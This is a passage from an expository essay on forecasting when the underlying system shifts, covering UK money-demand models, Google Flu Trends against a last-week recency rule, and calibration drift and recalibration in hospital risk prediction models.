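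The crude rules did well, but the most accurate method was a detailed model with the right input, so the table doesn't support the idea that cruder is better. Among the methods that used only the old input, averaging recent growth did as well as differencing the model, because an average contains less of any one quarter's noise. An average reacts more slowly to a shift, but over these five years the gain in precision outweighed the delay.

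Both equilibrium-correction models had the advantage of using the current quarter's interest rate and inflation, which a real forecaster would not know in advance. When Hendry had the corrected model forecast those inputs too, its error rose from 1.14% to 1.59%. That was still the lowest error, but it was much closer to the differenced old model's 1.8%. The shift now appeared in the interest-rate equation instead, and that equation also forecast badly.

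The corrected model also benefited somewhat from hindsight. A year after the last of the 20 quarters, Hendry and Ericsson (1990), in *Modeling the Demand for Narrow Money in the United Kingdom*, presented equations that could explain the "recent explosion in M1". Taylor's *Financial Innovation, Inflation and the Stability of the Demand for Broad Money* gives the diagnosis some independent support. Its equation for a wider measure of money included the interest rate on the new chequing accounts and forecast well for the twenty quarters from 1981 to 1985. However, the M1 test covers a single shift, which Hendry chose because it was known to have caused trouble. The test illustrates well how the methods behave after a large shift, but it doesn't measure how often such shifts happen.

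### Wrong equations and shifted averages

Although the right input made a big difference here, Clements and Hendry argue that a wrong specification rarely causes forecast failure by itself, and that the main cause is unanticipated location shifts.

Forecast failure here means that a model does much worse than its own record suggested it would. A baker who ignores the weather will make larger errors than one who allows for it. But the average of past sales already includes the average effect of the weather, so the baker's forecasts will be too high about as often as too low, with errors about as large as before. If the weather becomes colder on average, sales move to a new level and the forecasts are wrong in the same direction week after week.

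Hendry and Mizon (2012), in *Forecasting from Structural Econometric Models*, demonstrate this with artificial data. Their equation is

x' = m + ρx + z + noise

where x' is the next value of x, m is a constant and z is an outside influence. The number ρ is the share of each value that carries over to the next. The long-run average of x is then

(m + average of z) / (1 − ρ)

They fitted models to data with ρ at 0.8, then halved it to 0.4 for five periods.

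| Change in the system | Average before | Average after | Forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ρ halved, m = 0, average z = 0 | 0 | 0 | Barely affected |
| ρ halved, m = 10, average z = 0 | 50 | 17 | Far too high |
| ρ halved, m = 0, average z = 10 | 50 | 17 | Far too high |
| ρ halved, m raised from 10 to 50, average z = 10 | 100 | 100 | No failure |

In the third row, the forecaster had the right equation for the old data and knew the future values of z, yet the forecasts were as bad as in the second row. In the last row, the forecaster had left z out of the model and two of the system's numbers had changed enormously, but the forecasts stayed accurate because the changes happened to cancel, leaving the average at 100. Each case used only one random series, but Hendry and Mizon also derive the result algebraically, as does Hendry, by splitting forecast error into six parts.

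A model that has always forecast badly does not "fail" in this sense. The Freshman's eight-week forecasts for the pond were useless, but they would have been equally useless on the old data, so Clements and Hendry would not count them as a failure. But someone choosing a model for a decision cares how large its errors are as well as whether they were unexpected.

A location shift can also make a wrong specification harmful. For twenty years, the M1 model's omission of the interest paid on chequing accounts did little harm because the rate was close to zero. The omission became serious only when the average rate rose to 7.2%. A forecaster can't find such a missing variable by testing the model on old data, because it has no effect there.

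A forecast failure is therefore weak evidence against the theory behind a model. Hendry and Mizon point out that many different combinations of changes can produce the same shift in the average, so it may take a long time to find out which one occurred. The naive rule's success is equally weak evidence that it describes the economy. A Treasury official who wanted to know how people would respond to higher interest rates could still have learned something from the old M1 model, but not from the naive rule, which forecasts the same growth as last quarter without using interest rates.

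### The limits of adaptive forecasts

In the first column of the earlier table, all three methods forecast no growth when the true figure was 5%. If the equilibrium shifts after a forecast, last quarter's growth doesn't reflect the shift, so neither differencing nor an intercept correction can help until the next forecast. Someone who forecasts every quarter soon benefits, but a company that sets its budget once every five years may be stuck with the error for all five years.

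The other limit is a loss of precision when nothing has shifted. Differencing the corrected M1 model, which needed no repair, raised its error from 1.14% to 1.79%. The loss was smaller in one of Hendry and Mizon's simulations without a shift, where the adaptive method had an error of 1.0 and the fitted model had an error of 0.87. Hendry compares this loss to an insurance premium, which is wasted in years without an accident.

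Castle, Clements and Hendry (2015), in *Robust approaches to forecasting*, find that an adaptive rule helps when the shift is large relative to the noise. They also examine what happens when the latest figure is wrong, a common problem because statistical offices often revise their first estimates. An adaptive rule carries such a mistake into the next forecast. A forecaster should adjust to a real shift but not to a measurement error, and can't tell which has occurred from only one new figure.

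In the 2008 recession, an adaptive model forecast British output better than a fitted one. Hendry and Mizon fitted a simple model of output growth to data from 1989 to 2007. In annual terms, its forecast for each quarter was 1.2% plus 0.537 times the previous quarter's growth, which implies a long-run average of 2.6% a year. When output was falling fastest, at an annual rate of about 9%, the model's forecast for the next quarter was a fall of only 3.6%, nearly halfway back to that average. An adaptive version, which added half of the latest change in growth to the latest growth rate, roughly halved the error over the first five quarters. It was still less accurate than it had been in the past, because the drop in output was larger than any in the earlier data.

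The same group of economists later tested more models. One forecast output growth, inflation and interest rates together from their recent values, and its error for annual growth from 2008 to 2011 was 2.0 percentage points. Differencing the model while keeping its fitted numbers reduced the error to 1.1. Repeating the last growth rate gave an error of 1.6, and assuming that the latest change in the growth rate would continue gave 1.2. The lowest error, 1.0, came from a model that used only past growth, with last quarter's error added to its forecasts. So the old estimates were still useful, but the best forecasts that used them were only slightly more accurate than the best crude rule.

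Unemployment was a contrasting case, rising only from 5.5% to 8% in 2008–2009 although output fell by about 6%. In the early 1990s, it had risen from 7% to 10% when output fell by just 2%. The researchers forecast unemployment from its own past values and the gap between the real interest rate (the rate after inflation) and economic growth. The Bank of England cut interest rates as growth collapsed, so the changes largely offset each other and the average level of unemployment didn't shift much.

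In this case the fitted model was more accurate. For 2009–2014, its best version had an error of 0.79 percentage points, compared with 1.0 for repeating the previous year's rate. Differencing it raised the error to 1.13. With only six annual forecasts, the exact ranking means little. But adaptive methods had done best on the same series for 1944–1949 and 1975–1980, when the level of unemployment did shift. The ranking therefore depended on whether the average had moved, even within the same country and, for output and unemployment after 2008, the same recession.

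### Forecasting the shift itself

An adaptive method limits forecast errors after a shift, but to avoid the first large error, a forecaster would have to predict the shift. According to Castle, Fawcett and Hendry (2011), in *Forecasting breaks and forecasting during breaks*, the shift must be predictable from information available at the time of the forecast, and the forecaster must be able to choose and fit a suitable model beforehand. They distinguish information about the economy's normal workings from information about what causes breaks. The second kind may have little to do with ordinary economic statistics, and could include a planned change in the law.

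For M1, some of that information was public. In the Budget speech of 13 March 1984, recorded in Hansard, the Chancellor said that the rapid growth of deposits paying interest had made M1 an increasingly poor measure of spending money, and added, "The signs are that this will continue." The speech came several months before the first of Hendry's 20 forecasts.

The old model could even have predicted the size of the shift. It estimated, from data before the change, that money demand falls by 7.3% for each extra percentage point of lost interest. An economist who expected chequing accounts to pay about 7% could have multiplied the two figures and predicted that money demand would rise by roughly half. The naive rule could not have predicted this before people moved their money, because it doesn't estimate how they respond to interest. The economist would still have had to guess what rate the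 banks would offer and how quickly customers would take it up, and twenty years of data on accounts that mostly paid nothing would have helped little with either guess.

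## Google Flu Trends versus last week's figure

The old model of British money demand went wrong because one of its inputs, an interest rate, stopped measuring what it used to. Google Flu Trends, a website that Google ran from 2008 to 2015, estimated how much flu there was from what people typed into Google. Every one of its inputs could fail in the same way, because both the people and the search engine kept changing.

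Each week, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, publishes the percentage of doctor visits that were by patients with flu-like symptoms. Collecting the data takes one to two weeks, whereas Google could count searches within a day. The crude alternative uses only the latest CDC figure and assumes that this week's will be the same.

### From 50 million searches to one number

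Google's engineers took the 50 million most common searches in the United States and calculated each one's weekly share of all searches. They tested how closely each search on its own followed the CDC figure in each of nine regions, fitting 450 million small models. They then ranked the searches, combined them from the top down, and found that the top 45 gave the closest match.

The final equation was tiny by comparison. Let Q be the share of all searches that used one of the 45 terms, and I the share of doctor visits for flu-like illness. Then

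ln(I / (1 − I)) = α × ln(Q / (1 − Q)) + error

The engineers fitted a single α for all nine regions. If both shares are small and α is close to 1, doubling the number of flu searches roughly doubles the estimated number of flu visits.

Google's engineers fitted the model to 128 weeks between September 2003 and March 2007. On 42 later weeks they had held back, its estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with the CDC figures. But the CDC data covered only the flu season, so the engineers had never fitted the model to a summer. The model also took in no official figures during a season, as the Google engineer Christian Stefansen (2014) explained in *Google Flu Trends gets a brand new engine*. If people began to search differently, nothing would correct the estimates until someone refitted the model.

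### The swine flu miss

Swine flu, a new strain, reached the United States in spring 2009, about five months after Google Flu Trends launched. In that first wave, the CDC figure peaked at 2.7% and Google's estimate at 1.5% (Olson, Konty and colleagues, 2013, *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza*). The model picked up about 3% of the outbreak, measured as visits above the normal level for the time of year.

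In *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States*, a joint study by Google and the CDC, Cook, Conrad and colleagues (2011) examined which search terms had failed to track flu. About three-quarters of the searches in the model concerned antibiotics, complications such as pneumonia and bronchitis, or related illnesses such as strep throat. Only 8% concerned the symptoms of flu itself. In ordinary winters, searches for "symptoms of bronchitis" had risen and fallen with flu. During the pandemic they were much lower than the number of flu visits implied, while searches for "symptoms of flu" still followed the CDC figure closely.

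In September 2009 Google introduced a new version of Flu Trends with about 160 search terms, only 11 of them from the old version. Flu symptoms accounted for 69% of its searches. Its estimates matched the spring and summer of 2009 well, but the engineers had fitted it to those months. The autumn wave was a better test, and its estimates were close there too, with a peak of 7.1% against the CDC's 7.7%.

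Both versions did worse in live use than on the data used to fit them. Olson and colleagues found that the original accounted for 91% of the week-to-week variation in the fitting period and 64% afterwards. For the 2009 version, the figures were 94% and 73%.

### More than double the official figure

Cook and colleagues wrote in 2011 that Google updated its models every year. In 2013, Copeland, Romano and colleagues admitted in *Google Disease Trends*, Google's own account of what went wrong next, that the company had skipped these updates because the 2009 version had seemed to be working. That version stayed in use for four years.

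From August 2011 to September 2013, Google Flu Trends' estimates were too high in 100 of 108 weeks. For the week starting 13 January 2013, it estimated that flu accounted for 10.56% of doctor visits, when the CDC figure was 4.52%. *Nature* reported that February that Google's estimates were more than double the official level.

Copeland and colleagues say Google cared mainly about when a season began and peaked, and less about its size. But Google's estimates also got the timing wrong that winter, putting the start of the epidemic eight weeks too early and its peak three weeks too late by Olson and colleagues' measure. The estimates still accounted for 90% of the week-to-week variation within the season. Measures based on correlation miss this kind of failure, because an estimate that is exactly double the true figure every week is perfectly correlated with it.

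For the next season, Google reduced the influence of searches that surged along with news coverage and switched to ElasticNet, a fitting method that gives each search term its own weight and shrinks the weights to limit overfitting. Copeland and colleagues show that refitting the existing model to data up to 2012 would have lowered the estimate from 10.56% to 8.21%, while ElasticNet gave 5.82%. The failure to refit the model each year therefore explains part of the error, but refitting alone would still have left the estimate far too high.

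### Why the estimates went wrong

David Lazer and colleagues (2014), in *The Parable of Google Flu*, proposed several causes, including chance. The engineers had searched 50 million terms for matches to 1,152 data points (128 weeks in nine regions). If only one unrelated term in a million happened to follow the flu figures, there would be 50 such terms, more than the 45 the model used. The data also covered just four winters, so anything people look up in winter would seem to track flu. Lazer and colleagues call the first version "part flu detector, part winter detector". "High school basketball", for example, was among the 100 best-matching searches, though not among the final 45.

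Chance correlations explain the swine flu miss better than the later overestimates, but they explain only part of it. Bronchitis and pneumonia are complications of flu, so a stricter screen for coincidences would have removed searches about basketball and kept those about bronchitis. The model would still have failed when flu arrived in spring and people searched for its complications less often.

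Another possible cause is that healthy people began searching for information about flu. Google blamed the 2013 error on heavy news coverage, and there was some evidence for this, since searches for one of the model's terms had risen immediately after a newspaper printed it in 2008. The system had detectors to remove sudden spikes, but they were designed to catch surges of a few days and missed one that lasted a whole season.

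Lazer and colleagues doubt that this was the main cause, because the estimates had been too high since 2011. Google's figure was already about 65% above the CDC's in the first week of 2012. They add that the 2009 version had handled the panics over bird flu in 2005–2006 and swine flu in 2009. That second argument is weaker than it looks, because the engineers built the 2009 version with data from both panics and would have tended to leave out any term that had surged with the news.

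Lazer and colleagues favour the explanation that Google changed its own search engine. The company reported in June 2011 that it had begun suggesting additional searches, and in February 2012 that it was showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as "fever" or "cough". Someone who typed "cough" might then search for flu as well, and if each patient made two flu searches instead of one, the model's estimate of flu would double.

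The timing fits, because the long run of overestimates began two months after the first of these changes. Searches for flu treatments, and for how to tell flu from a cold, also rose and fell with the model's errors. But Google changed its search engine constantly, 86 times in June and July 2012 alone, and never published the model's search terms. This explanation is therefore plausible, but the evidence is circumstantial, and outsiders can't tell how much of the error came from Google's changes and how much from the news.

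### The recency rule

A forecaster could reduce the error without knowing its cause. Lazer and colleagues found that one week's error predicted the next week's, so the official figures, even a week or two late, contained most of the information needed to correct the model. The table uses Copeland and colleagues' weekly figures for the worst month. The last row shows Google's estimate after an intercept correction for the previous week's error, like the correction used for money demand.

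| Week starting | 30 Dec 2012 | 6 Jan 2013 | 13 Jan | 20 Jan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDC figure (%) | 4.65 | 4.33 | 4.52 | 4.22 |
| Google Flu Trends | 8.62 | 10.11 | 10.56 | 9.41 |
| Previous week's CDC figure | 6.07 | 4.65 | 4.33 | 4.52 |
| Google Flu Trends, corrected | 6.79 | 6.14 | 4.78 | 3.37 |

Google's estimates were off by 5.2 percentage points on average. The corrected estimates were off by 1.3, and repeating the previous week's CDC figure gave an average error of 0.6.

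In *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence* (2022), Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues tested this rule, which they call the recency heuristic, on every week for which Google's estimates exist, from 18 March 2007 to 9 August 2015. Its mean absolute error (the average miss, ignoring direction) was 0.20 percentage points, compared with 0.38 for Google Flu Trends. In each of the ten US regions, the rule was closer than Google Flu Trends in most weeks.

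They report one comparison for all versions of the system together and another for the period after the first revision. In the later period, the error was 0.19 for the rule and still 0.38 for Google. They conclude that the 2009 revision brought no improvement, but that doesn't follow, because the two periods had different epidemics. The revision did help before the system shifted again. When Cook and colleagues compared both versions on the same weeks in the autumn of 2009, the old one had a typical error of 2.3 percentage points and the new one 0.7.

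The test also slightly understates the rule's error, because it uses figures that the CDC revised as late reports arrived. A forecaster at the time would have had only the first version. When Katsikopoulos and colleagues repeated the test with first versions, for the weeks where these exist, the rule's error rose to 0.27 and Google's was 0.42. The forecaster must also wait until Friday, when the CDC publishes the previous week's figure. Earlier in the week, the latest figure is a week older. That may not matter much, since Lazer and colleagues found that even three-week-old CDC data gave a better estimate of current flu than Google did.

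### Simple or adaptive?

Katsikopoulos and colleagues say the rule succeeds because it has no fitted numbers, so it can't overfit, and because it responds at once when the world changes. Jennifer Castle (2021), in *Commentary on “Transparent modelling of influenza incidence”*, argues that only the second reason matters. Castle, who has worked with Hendry on location shifts, says their paper confuses simplicity with adaptability. Like the differenced money-demand model, the rule has no fixed average to return to, and a complex model could also be built without one.

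Three details of the flu comparison support Castle. First, Katsikopoulos and colleagues also tested a rule that repeats the figure from the same week a year earlier. It is as simple as the recency rule, but it reacts a year late, and its error was 0.73, nearly twice Google's. Second, a regression with two numbers refitted every week was about as accurate as the recency rule. Third, it's not obvious that Google's model was complex. Choosing the search terms took an enormous amount of computing, but the final equation had one multiplier, and Google's engineers thought the model might have failed because it was too simple.

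Castle also argues that large models need not overfit, because a modeller can set a strict standard for keeping variables. With 10,000 irrelevant candidates and a one in 10,000 chance of keeping each, one is kept on average. In *Reply to commentaries on "Transparent modelling of influenza incidence"* (2022), Katsikopoulos and colleagues answer that Google's model failed even though Google had cut 50 million search terms to 45. Castle's standard would have kept about 5,000 irrelevant terms from Google's list, so Google would have needed a far stricter one. Even that would not have removed terms with a real connection to flu, such as bronchitis.

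The two sides are close on the main point. The reply accepts that system shocks are a major challenge and that the link between adaptability and simplicity needs study. It adds that adaptability is a property of a single model, whereas Katsikopoulos and colleagues want a theory of which model suits which situation.

The recency rule has an obvious weakness when an epidemic is growing fast, as Castle points out. If cases double every week, from 100 to 200 to 400, last week's figure is always half of the true one. The reply tests a formula, proposed by the forecasting researcher Kesten Green, that adds part of the latest change:

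forecast = last figure + a × (last figure − the one before)

When a is 0, this is the recency rule. When a is 1, it assumes that the latest change will repeat. For the doubling epidemic, that gives a forecast of 300 when the actual figure is 400, which is closer than the recency rule gets but still a quarter too low. The choice of a hardly matters on the US flu data. The average error stays between 0.172 and 0.198 for every value from 0 to 1, because flu visits seldom change much from one week to the next.

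The reply also cites a COVID-19 example from Austria, where a rule based on the largest two-day trend in the latest week forecast cases more accurately than the government's expert team, which combined several detailed epidemic models. That result comes from a news magazine's report on one country, and Castle cites other work in which the ranking of statistical and epidemic models changed with the stage of the pandemic.

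### What last week's figure can't do

The epidemic modeller Robert Moss, in *Commentary on “Transparent modeling of influenza incidence”*, objects that the rule looks only one week ahead, which gives health services too little time to prepare. It also can't be used to compare policies. A government deciding whether to require face masks needs one forecast with masks and another without, and last week's figure is the same for both. Moss recommends averaging several models, or using models of how people become infected and recover, though these are hard to fit.

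Moss still thinks the rule is useful as a baseline for other models to beat. The CDC's FluSight competition, in which research teams submit flu forecasts, already uses a simple baseline this way. Teams can then find out that an elaborate model doesn't beat the baseline before anyone relies on the model.

Using last week's figure as the forecast also requires an official figure to exist. Lazer and colleagues think search data would be most valuable for small areas that the CDC can't survey in detail, and Google hoped to help countries without official flu tracking. But Google's engineers needed official figures to fit the model. According to Copeland and colleagues, this limited the countries where Google could offer it.

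### Adding searches to the official figures

If Castle is right, a more complicated model that is regularly updated with official figures should beat both Google's original system and the crude rule. Lazer and colleagues built one by combining Google's estimate with its system's recent errors, CDC figures at least two weeks old and the time of year. Their follow-up, *Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick* (2014), repeats the comparison for the first 30 weeks after Google's 2013 revision. The table gives mean absolute errors in percentage points.

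| Version of Google Flu Trends | Google alone | Older CDC figures and time of year | Both, with recent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 version, tested up to 2013 | 0.486 | 0.311 | 0.232 |
| 2013 version, first 30 weeks | 0.211 | 0.233 | 0.085 |

The combined model has the smallest error in both rows, so the searches contained useful information even while Google's own estimates were badly wrong. The gap in the second row covers only 30 weeks and could be due to chance, but the combined model's advantage across the separate regions was too consistent to be explained by chance. The 2013 revision made Google's estimates much more accurate, though they were still too high in 23 of 31 weeks.

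Santillana and colleagues (2014) went further and proposed a model that chooses its search terms automatically and updates each week as new CDC figures arrive. Yang, Santillana and Kou's *Accurate estimation of influenza epidemics using Google search data via ARGO* describes a related model, ARGO ("AutoRegression with GOogle search data"). Autoregression means predicting a series from its own recent values. The crude rule is the simplest case, with a weight of one on last week's figure and zero on everything else. A model like ARGO can learn other weights from recent data, and if a search term stops tracking flu, refitting reduces that term's influence.

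Google adopted the same principle in October 2014, when Stefansen announced a model that would take in CDC data as the season progressed. The company closed the public website in August 2015. In *The Next Chapter for Flu Trends* (2015), Google said it would instead give the search data to the CDC and to research groups at Columbia University and Boston Children's Hospital. Google told MobiHealthNews that the decision didn't reflect a loss of confidence in the data (*Google Flu Trends website shuts down*).

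The online essay *Bring back Google Flu Trends* summarises the best evidence that Google gave up too early, which comes from two epidemiologists, Sasikiran Kandula and Jeffrey Shaman. They corrected Google's estimates with a random forest, which averages the predictions of many branching sets of rules. The inputs were Google's estimates and the CDC figures from the previous three weeks. In almost every season they examined, the corrected estimates were closer to the CDC's final figures than the CDC's own first reports were. That should be a harder standard than last week's figure, since the first report already contains data from the week in question. The corrected model also did well in the unusually large epidemics of 2017–2018 and 2018–2019.

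Then COVID-19 changed how people search, and in the spring of 2020 searches for "flu" surged although flu was at a normal level for the time of year. A system that refits every week can recover from such a surge, but for the first few weeks it still relies on the old relationship between searches and flu, so last week's official figure may be the safer guide. Google researchers have since published a new flu model based on modern AI methods, according to Tom's Hardware's *Much maligned Google Flu Trends service gets an AI reboot*. To show what the searches add, they would need to compare it with the same model given only the official figures, and with last week's figure.

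## Hospital risk models as patients and practice change

A hospital risk model gives each patient a probability, such as a 20% chance of kidney damage after an operation. Researchers can soon check a weekly flu forecast against the official figure, but to check a 20% risk they need the records of many patients, because each patient either has the damage or doesn't. They have often fitted both simple and flexible models to the same hospital records, so they can test whether flexible models lose accuracy faster.

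### Ranking patients and giving correct probabilities

A risk model can fail in two largely unrelated ways. The first is to rank patients wrongly. Researchers call ranking ability discrimination and measure it with the c-statistic, or AUC. This is the chance that the model gave a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who had the outcome than to a randomly chosen patient who didn't, with ties counting as half. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

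The second failure is poor calibration, where the predicted probabilities don't match how often the event happens. Calibration drift is a loss of calibration over time.

Suppose a model sorts 1,020 surgical patients into three groups, and its probabilities are exactly right when the hospital adopts it. Better care then halves every patient's odds of kidney damage. (The odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so 20% is odds of 1 to 4.)

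| Group | Patients | Predicted risk | Predicted cases | Risk after the change | Cases after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 780 | 5% | 39 | 2.6% | 20 |
| Medium | 180 | 20% | 36 | 11.1% | 20 |
| High | 60 | 50% | 30 | 33.3% | 20 |

The c-statistic was 0.74 before the change and 0.75 after it, so checking only how the model ranks patients would reveal no problem. But the model predicts 105 cases and there are 60. If the hospital gives extra monitoring to everyone with a predicted risk of at least 15%, it now monitors 180 medium-risk patients whose actual risk has fallen below that threshold.

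A crude rule would give every patient the current average risk, 5.9%. This is right on average but ignores differences between patients. Its typical error in a patient's risk is 7.6 percentage points, compared with 5.9 percentage points for the outdated model. Halving the odds predicted by the outdated model would remove its error completely, so the best choice here is to keep the detailed model and make that one correction.

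### Kidney injury in US veterans' hospitals

In *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury* (2017), Davis, Lasko and colleagues directly tested whether flexible methods drift more. They fitted seven models of patients' risk of developing acute kidney injury in hospital, using 2003 data on admissions to US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) hospitals. They then tested the unchanged models on the next nine years of admissions.

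Some of the seven methods were forms of logistic regression, a linear model whose output is the logarithm of the odds. One of these, ridge regression, shrinks the weights. The more flexible methods included random forests and neural networks, which can fit curves and combinations of inputs without a modeller specifying them.

*There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) reports that all seven models kept ranking patients about as well as before, with c-statistics of around 0.75. But the rate of kidney injury fell steadily from 7.7% to 6.2%, and every model increasingly overestimated the risk. This is a location shift, like the one in British money demand. By the end, a model that still predicted 7.7% on average would have overestimated the risk by about a quarter.

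The random forest and the neural network, the more flexible methods, stayed better calibrated than the regressions. Their overestimates of risk remained small, while the regressions' grew over the years. They also gave reliable probabilities over a wider range of risks, which covered more of the admissions.

Davis and colleagues linked the overestimates mainly to the falling rate of kidney injury. The methods began to differ in performance when the relationships between the inputs and kidney injury changed. *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models*, a Vanderbilt University thesis on the same hospitals, also covers models of death within 30 days of admission. Among those models, random forests and neural networks were less sensitive to changes in the mix of patients.

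A curved relationship between age and risk could explain this. Suppose the true risk is 4% at age 60, 8% at 70 and still 8% at 80. A straight line fitted mostly to people in their sixties and early seventies will give 12% at 80. This hardly matters while few patients are that old, but the average overestimate grows as the patients age. A random forest can learn that the risk levels off if the training records include enough 80-year-olds. Under the half-overlap condition, this extra rule is worth keeping because it still holds after the shift. The veterans did get older during the study, and more of them had a history of diabetes or cancer.

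Flexibility can't be the whole explanation, though. In the thesis, the ridge regression that predicted deaths drifted about as little as the random forest, although its equation has the same form as an ordinary logistic regression. Keeping the weights small seems to have given some of the same protection against drift. The evidence also comes from a single health system with very many records, where a flexible method has the best chance of learning patterns that last.

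EuroSCORE predicts the risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery. Van Calster and colleagues describe how far the model drifted when nobody updated it, using data from 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland.

| | Start of period (2001) | End of period (2011) |
|---|---|---|
| Average predicted risk | 5.6% | 7.6% |
| Actual death rate | 4.1% | 2.8% |
| Predicted deaths for each actual death | 1.4 | 2.7 |

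The predicted risks rose while deaths fell. Patients were older on average, and more of them had recently had a heart attack, so the model predicted higher risks for them. Meanwhile, anaesthesia, surgery and aftercare had improved, which may have made surgeons more willing to operate on such patients. The c-statistic varied between 0.79 and 0.85 with no steady decline.

### Decay in other fields

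In *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022) looked for decay in a wider range of data. Their 32 datasets covered waits for hospital examinations, flight delays, share prices and the weather in Basel. They fitted four kinds of model to a year of data from each dataset: ridge regression, random forests, neural networks and gradient boosting, which adds up many small decision trees. They then tested each model at different times after training and divided its squared error by its error when new. They repeated this from thousands of randomly chosen starting dates.

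Error grew as the model aged in 91% of the 128 model-dataset pairs. On one dataset, a neural network worked well for about a year and then deteriorated sharply, while a ridge regression fitted to the same data stayed accurate throughout. This reverses the pattern in the veterans' hospitals. But it is only one example, and the 91% figure doesn't show how large the decay usually was or which kind of model decayed most. The models also predicted quantities such as minutes of delay, so the results are not direct evidence about calibration.

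A frozen model always gives the same output for the same inputs, so its average error can grow only if the new cases differ in some way from those it was fitted to. Vela and colleagues conclude that "AI aging" is a separate phenomenon from changes in the data, because some models decayed and others didn't on datasets chosen to have no abrupt changes in the quantity to be predicted. That conclusion doesn't follow, since two models can rely on different patterns in the same data, and a change may break only one of those patterns. The relationship between inputs and outcome can also change while the outcome itself looks steady.

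Their results are more useful for deciding how much history to fit a model to. A neural network fitted to three months of weather data had larger seasonal swings in its error than one fitted to a full year. A full year covers every season, but a longer window may also include data from before a shift, as with stock returns.

### What the flexible methods had to offer in 2017

A hospital would have little reason to worry about the decay of flexible models if they were no better than simpler ones to begin with. In *A systematic review shows no performance benefit of machine learning*, Christodoulou, Ma and colleagues (2019) compared flexible models with logistic regression in 71 studies published between January 2016 and August 2017, so the review reflects how researchers worked at that time. The typical study had 1,250 patients and only eight events per input considered, far less data than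 a flexible method needs to do well. The review also excluded models of images and very large sets of measurements.

Of the 282 direct comparisons of ranking, 145 had a low risk of bias, and in those machine learning had no advantage over logistic regression on average. If logistic regression had a c-statistic of 0.75, the average for machine learning could plausibly have been anywhere from 0.71 to 0.78. In the other 137 comparisons, machine learning did better, by enough to raise a c-statistic of 0.75 to about 0.81. Researchers in these studies often tuned a model on the same patients they later used to test it, which favors whichever method has more settings to tune.

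The review can't show which methods decay faster, because only seven of the 71 studies tested their models on outside data, usually from a later period. And 79% of the studies didn't address calibration, so most would have missed the kind of drift that Davis and colleagues found.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

In recent studies, models have usually kept their ability to rank patients by risk for longer than they have stayed calibrated. In *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay*, researchers in Hong Kong fitted a separate boosted-tree model to each year's data from 2008 to 2017 and tested all ten on patients from 2018. The 2008 model ranked patients by risk of death almost as well as the 2017 model, with a c-statistic of 0.852 compared with 0.878. The 2013 model did best, at 0.881, so newer data didn't always help.

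*Prediction of moderate-to-severe postoperative thirst in general anesthesia patients* reports a c-statistic of 0.88 on 152 later patients, but the predicted probabilities were too high on average and much too extreme. The calibration slope was 0.58. A slope of 1 means that the predictions are spread out correctly, and a slope below 1 means that high predicted risks are too high and low ones too low. The later patients hardly differed from the earlier ones, so the extreme probabilities may come from overfitting, which would have affected the model from the start, rather than from any change at the hospital.

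Even a simple model can rank patients less accurately when it is used on later patients. *Development and Validation of a Machine Learning-Based Prediction Model for Illness Uncertainty* describes a scoring chart for cancer patients. The chart's c-statistic fell from 0.76 on the data used to fit it to 0.66 on later patients at the same centre, and its calibration also worsened.

The newer evidence on choosing between simple and flexible methods is mixed. *From Logistic Regression to Foundation Models*, a review, describes a study of hospital readmissions in which logistic regression kept a calibration slope of about 1 in later periods, while boosted trees and random forests had slopes of 0.88 to 0.93. This slightly favours the simpler method. If the average risk is 50% and the model predicts that average correctly, a slope of 0.9 means that patients with a predicted risk of 80% have a true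 risk of about 78%. *An explainable and leakage-aware machine learning model for early risk stratification* reports a larger failure, in a random forest for thyroid cancer that was applied at another hospital. The model still ranked patients well, with a c-statistic near 0.90, but its slope was 0.30, so under the same assumption a predicted risk of 80% would mean a true risk of about 60%. However, this was a move between hospitals, which can differ more than one hospital does from year to year.

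The drift can also be mild. In *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026), a British model of heart disease increasingly overestimated risk over time, as expected when the disease is becoming less common, but the errors were not large.

*Early Warning Systems for Acute Kidney Injury Prediction Before Clinical Onset*, a review of newer kidney models, concludes that when a hospital adopts a model from elsewhere, using few inputs and recalibrating locally matter more than the type of model. *Beyond Comparing Machine Learning and Logistic Regression in Clinical Prediction Modelling* argues that no method is best for all tabular clinical datasets, and that better data would help more than a more complex model. Neither paper supports a general rule that flexible models decay faster. The results of Davis and colleagues don't establish a general rule that they decay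 more slowly either, because the ranking of methods varies with the amount of data and with what changed.

### Four repairs, from one number to a new model

A hospital that finds its model has drifted can choose from four repairs, each of which changes more of the model than the one before. The two smallest leave the model as it is and correct its output:

new log-odds = a + b × old log-odds

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. Changing a, the intercept, multiplies every patient's odds by the same factor. Changing b, the slope, spreads the predictions out or pulls them together.

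To **adjust the intercept**, the hospital keeps b at 1 and chooses a so that the predicted number of cases matches the actual number. In the example with three groups, a is −0.69, which halves the odds. Economists corrected the money-demand forecasts in a similar way. The hospital needs only enough recent cases to estimate an average. With 100 cases of a rare event, the typical sampling error is about 10% of the rate. With fewer cases, the hospital may not be able to tell whether the model needs repair. In *Incremental Predictive Value of Post-Baseline Surgery and the Impact of Temporal Coding*, a model of deaths from a heart infection predicted a risk of 27.3% for 123 later patients, and the observed risk was 34.7%. With only 41 deaths, the 95% interval for the gap ran from −2.4 to 18.8 percentage points.

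**Adjusting the slope** *Against reflexive recalibration* cites two dementia models that, even with a new intercept, underestimated risk for low-risk people and overestimated it for high-risk people. A slope below 1 corrects that pattern. Estimating the slope takes more data than estimating the intercept, including outcomes for patients at both ends of the risk range. In the heart-infection study the slope was 1.03, but its interval ran from 0.71 to 1.34, and halving its width would take about four times as many deaths. Van Calster and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that a test on new patients needs at least 100 to 200 people in the smaller group, usually those who had the event.

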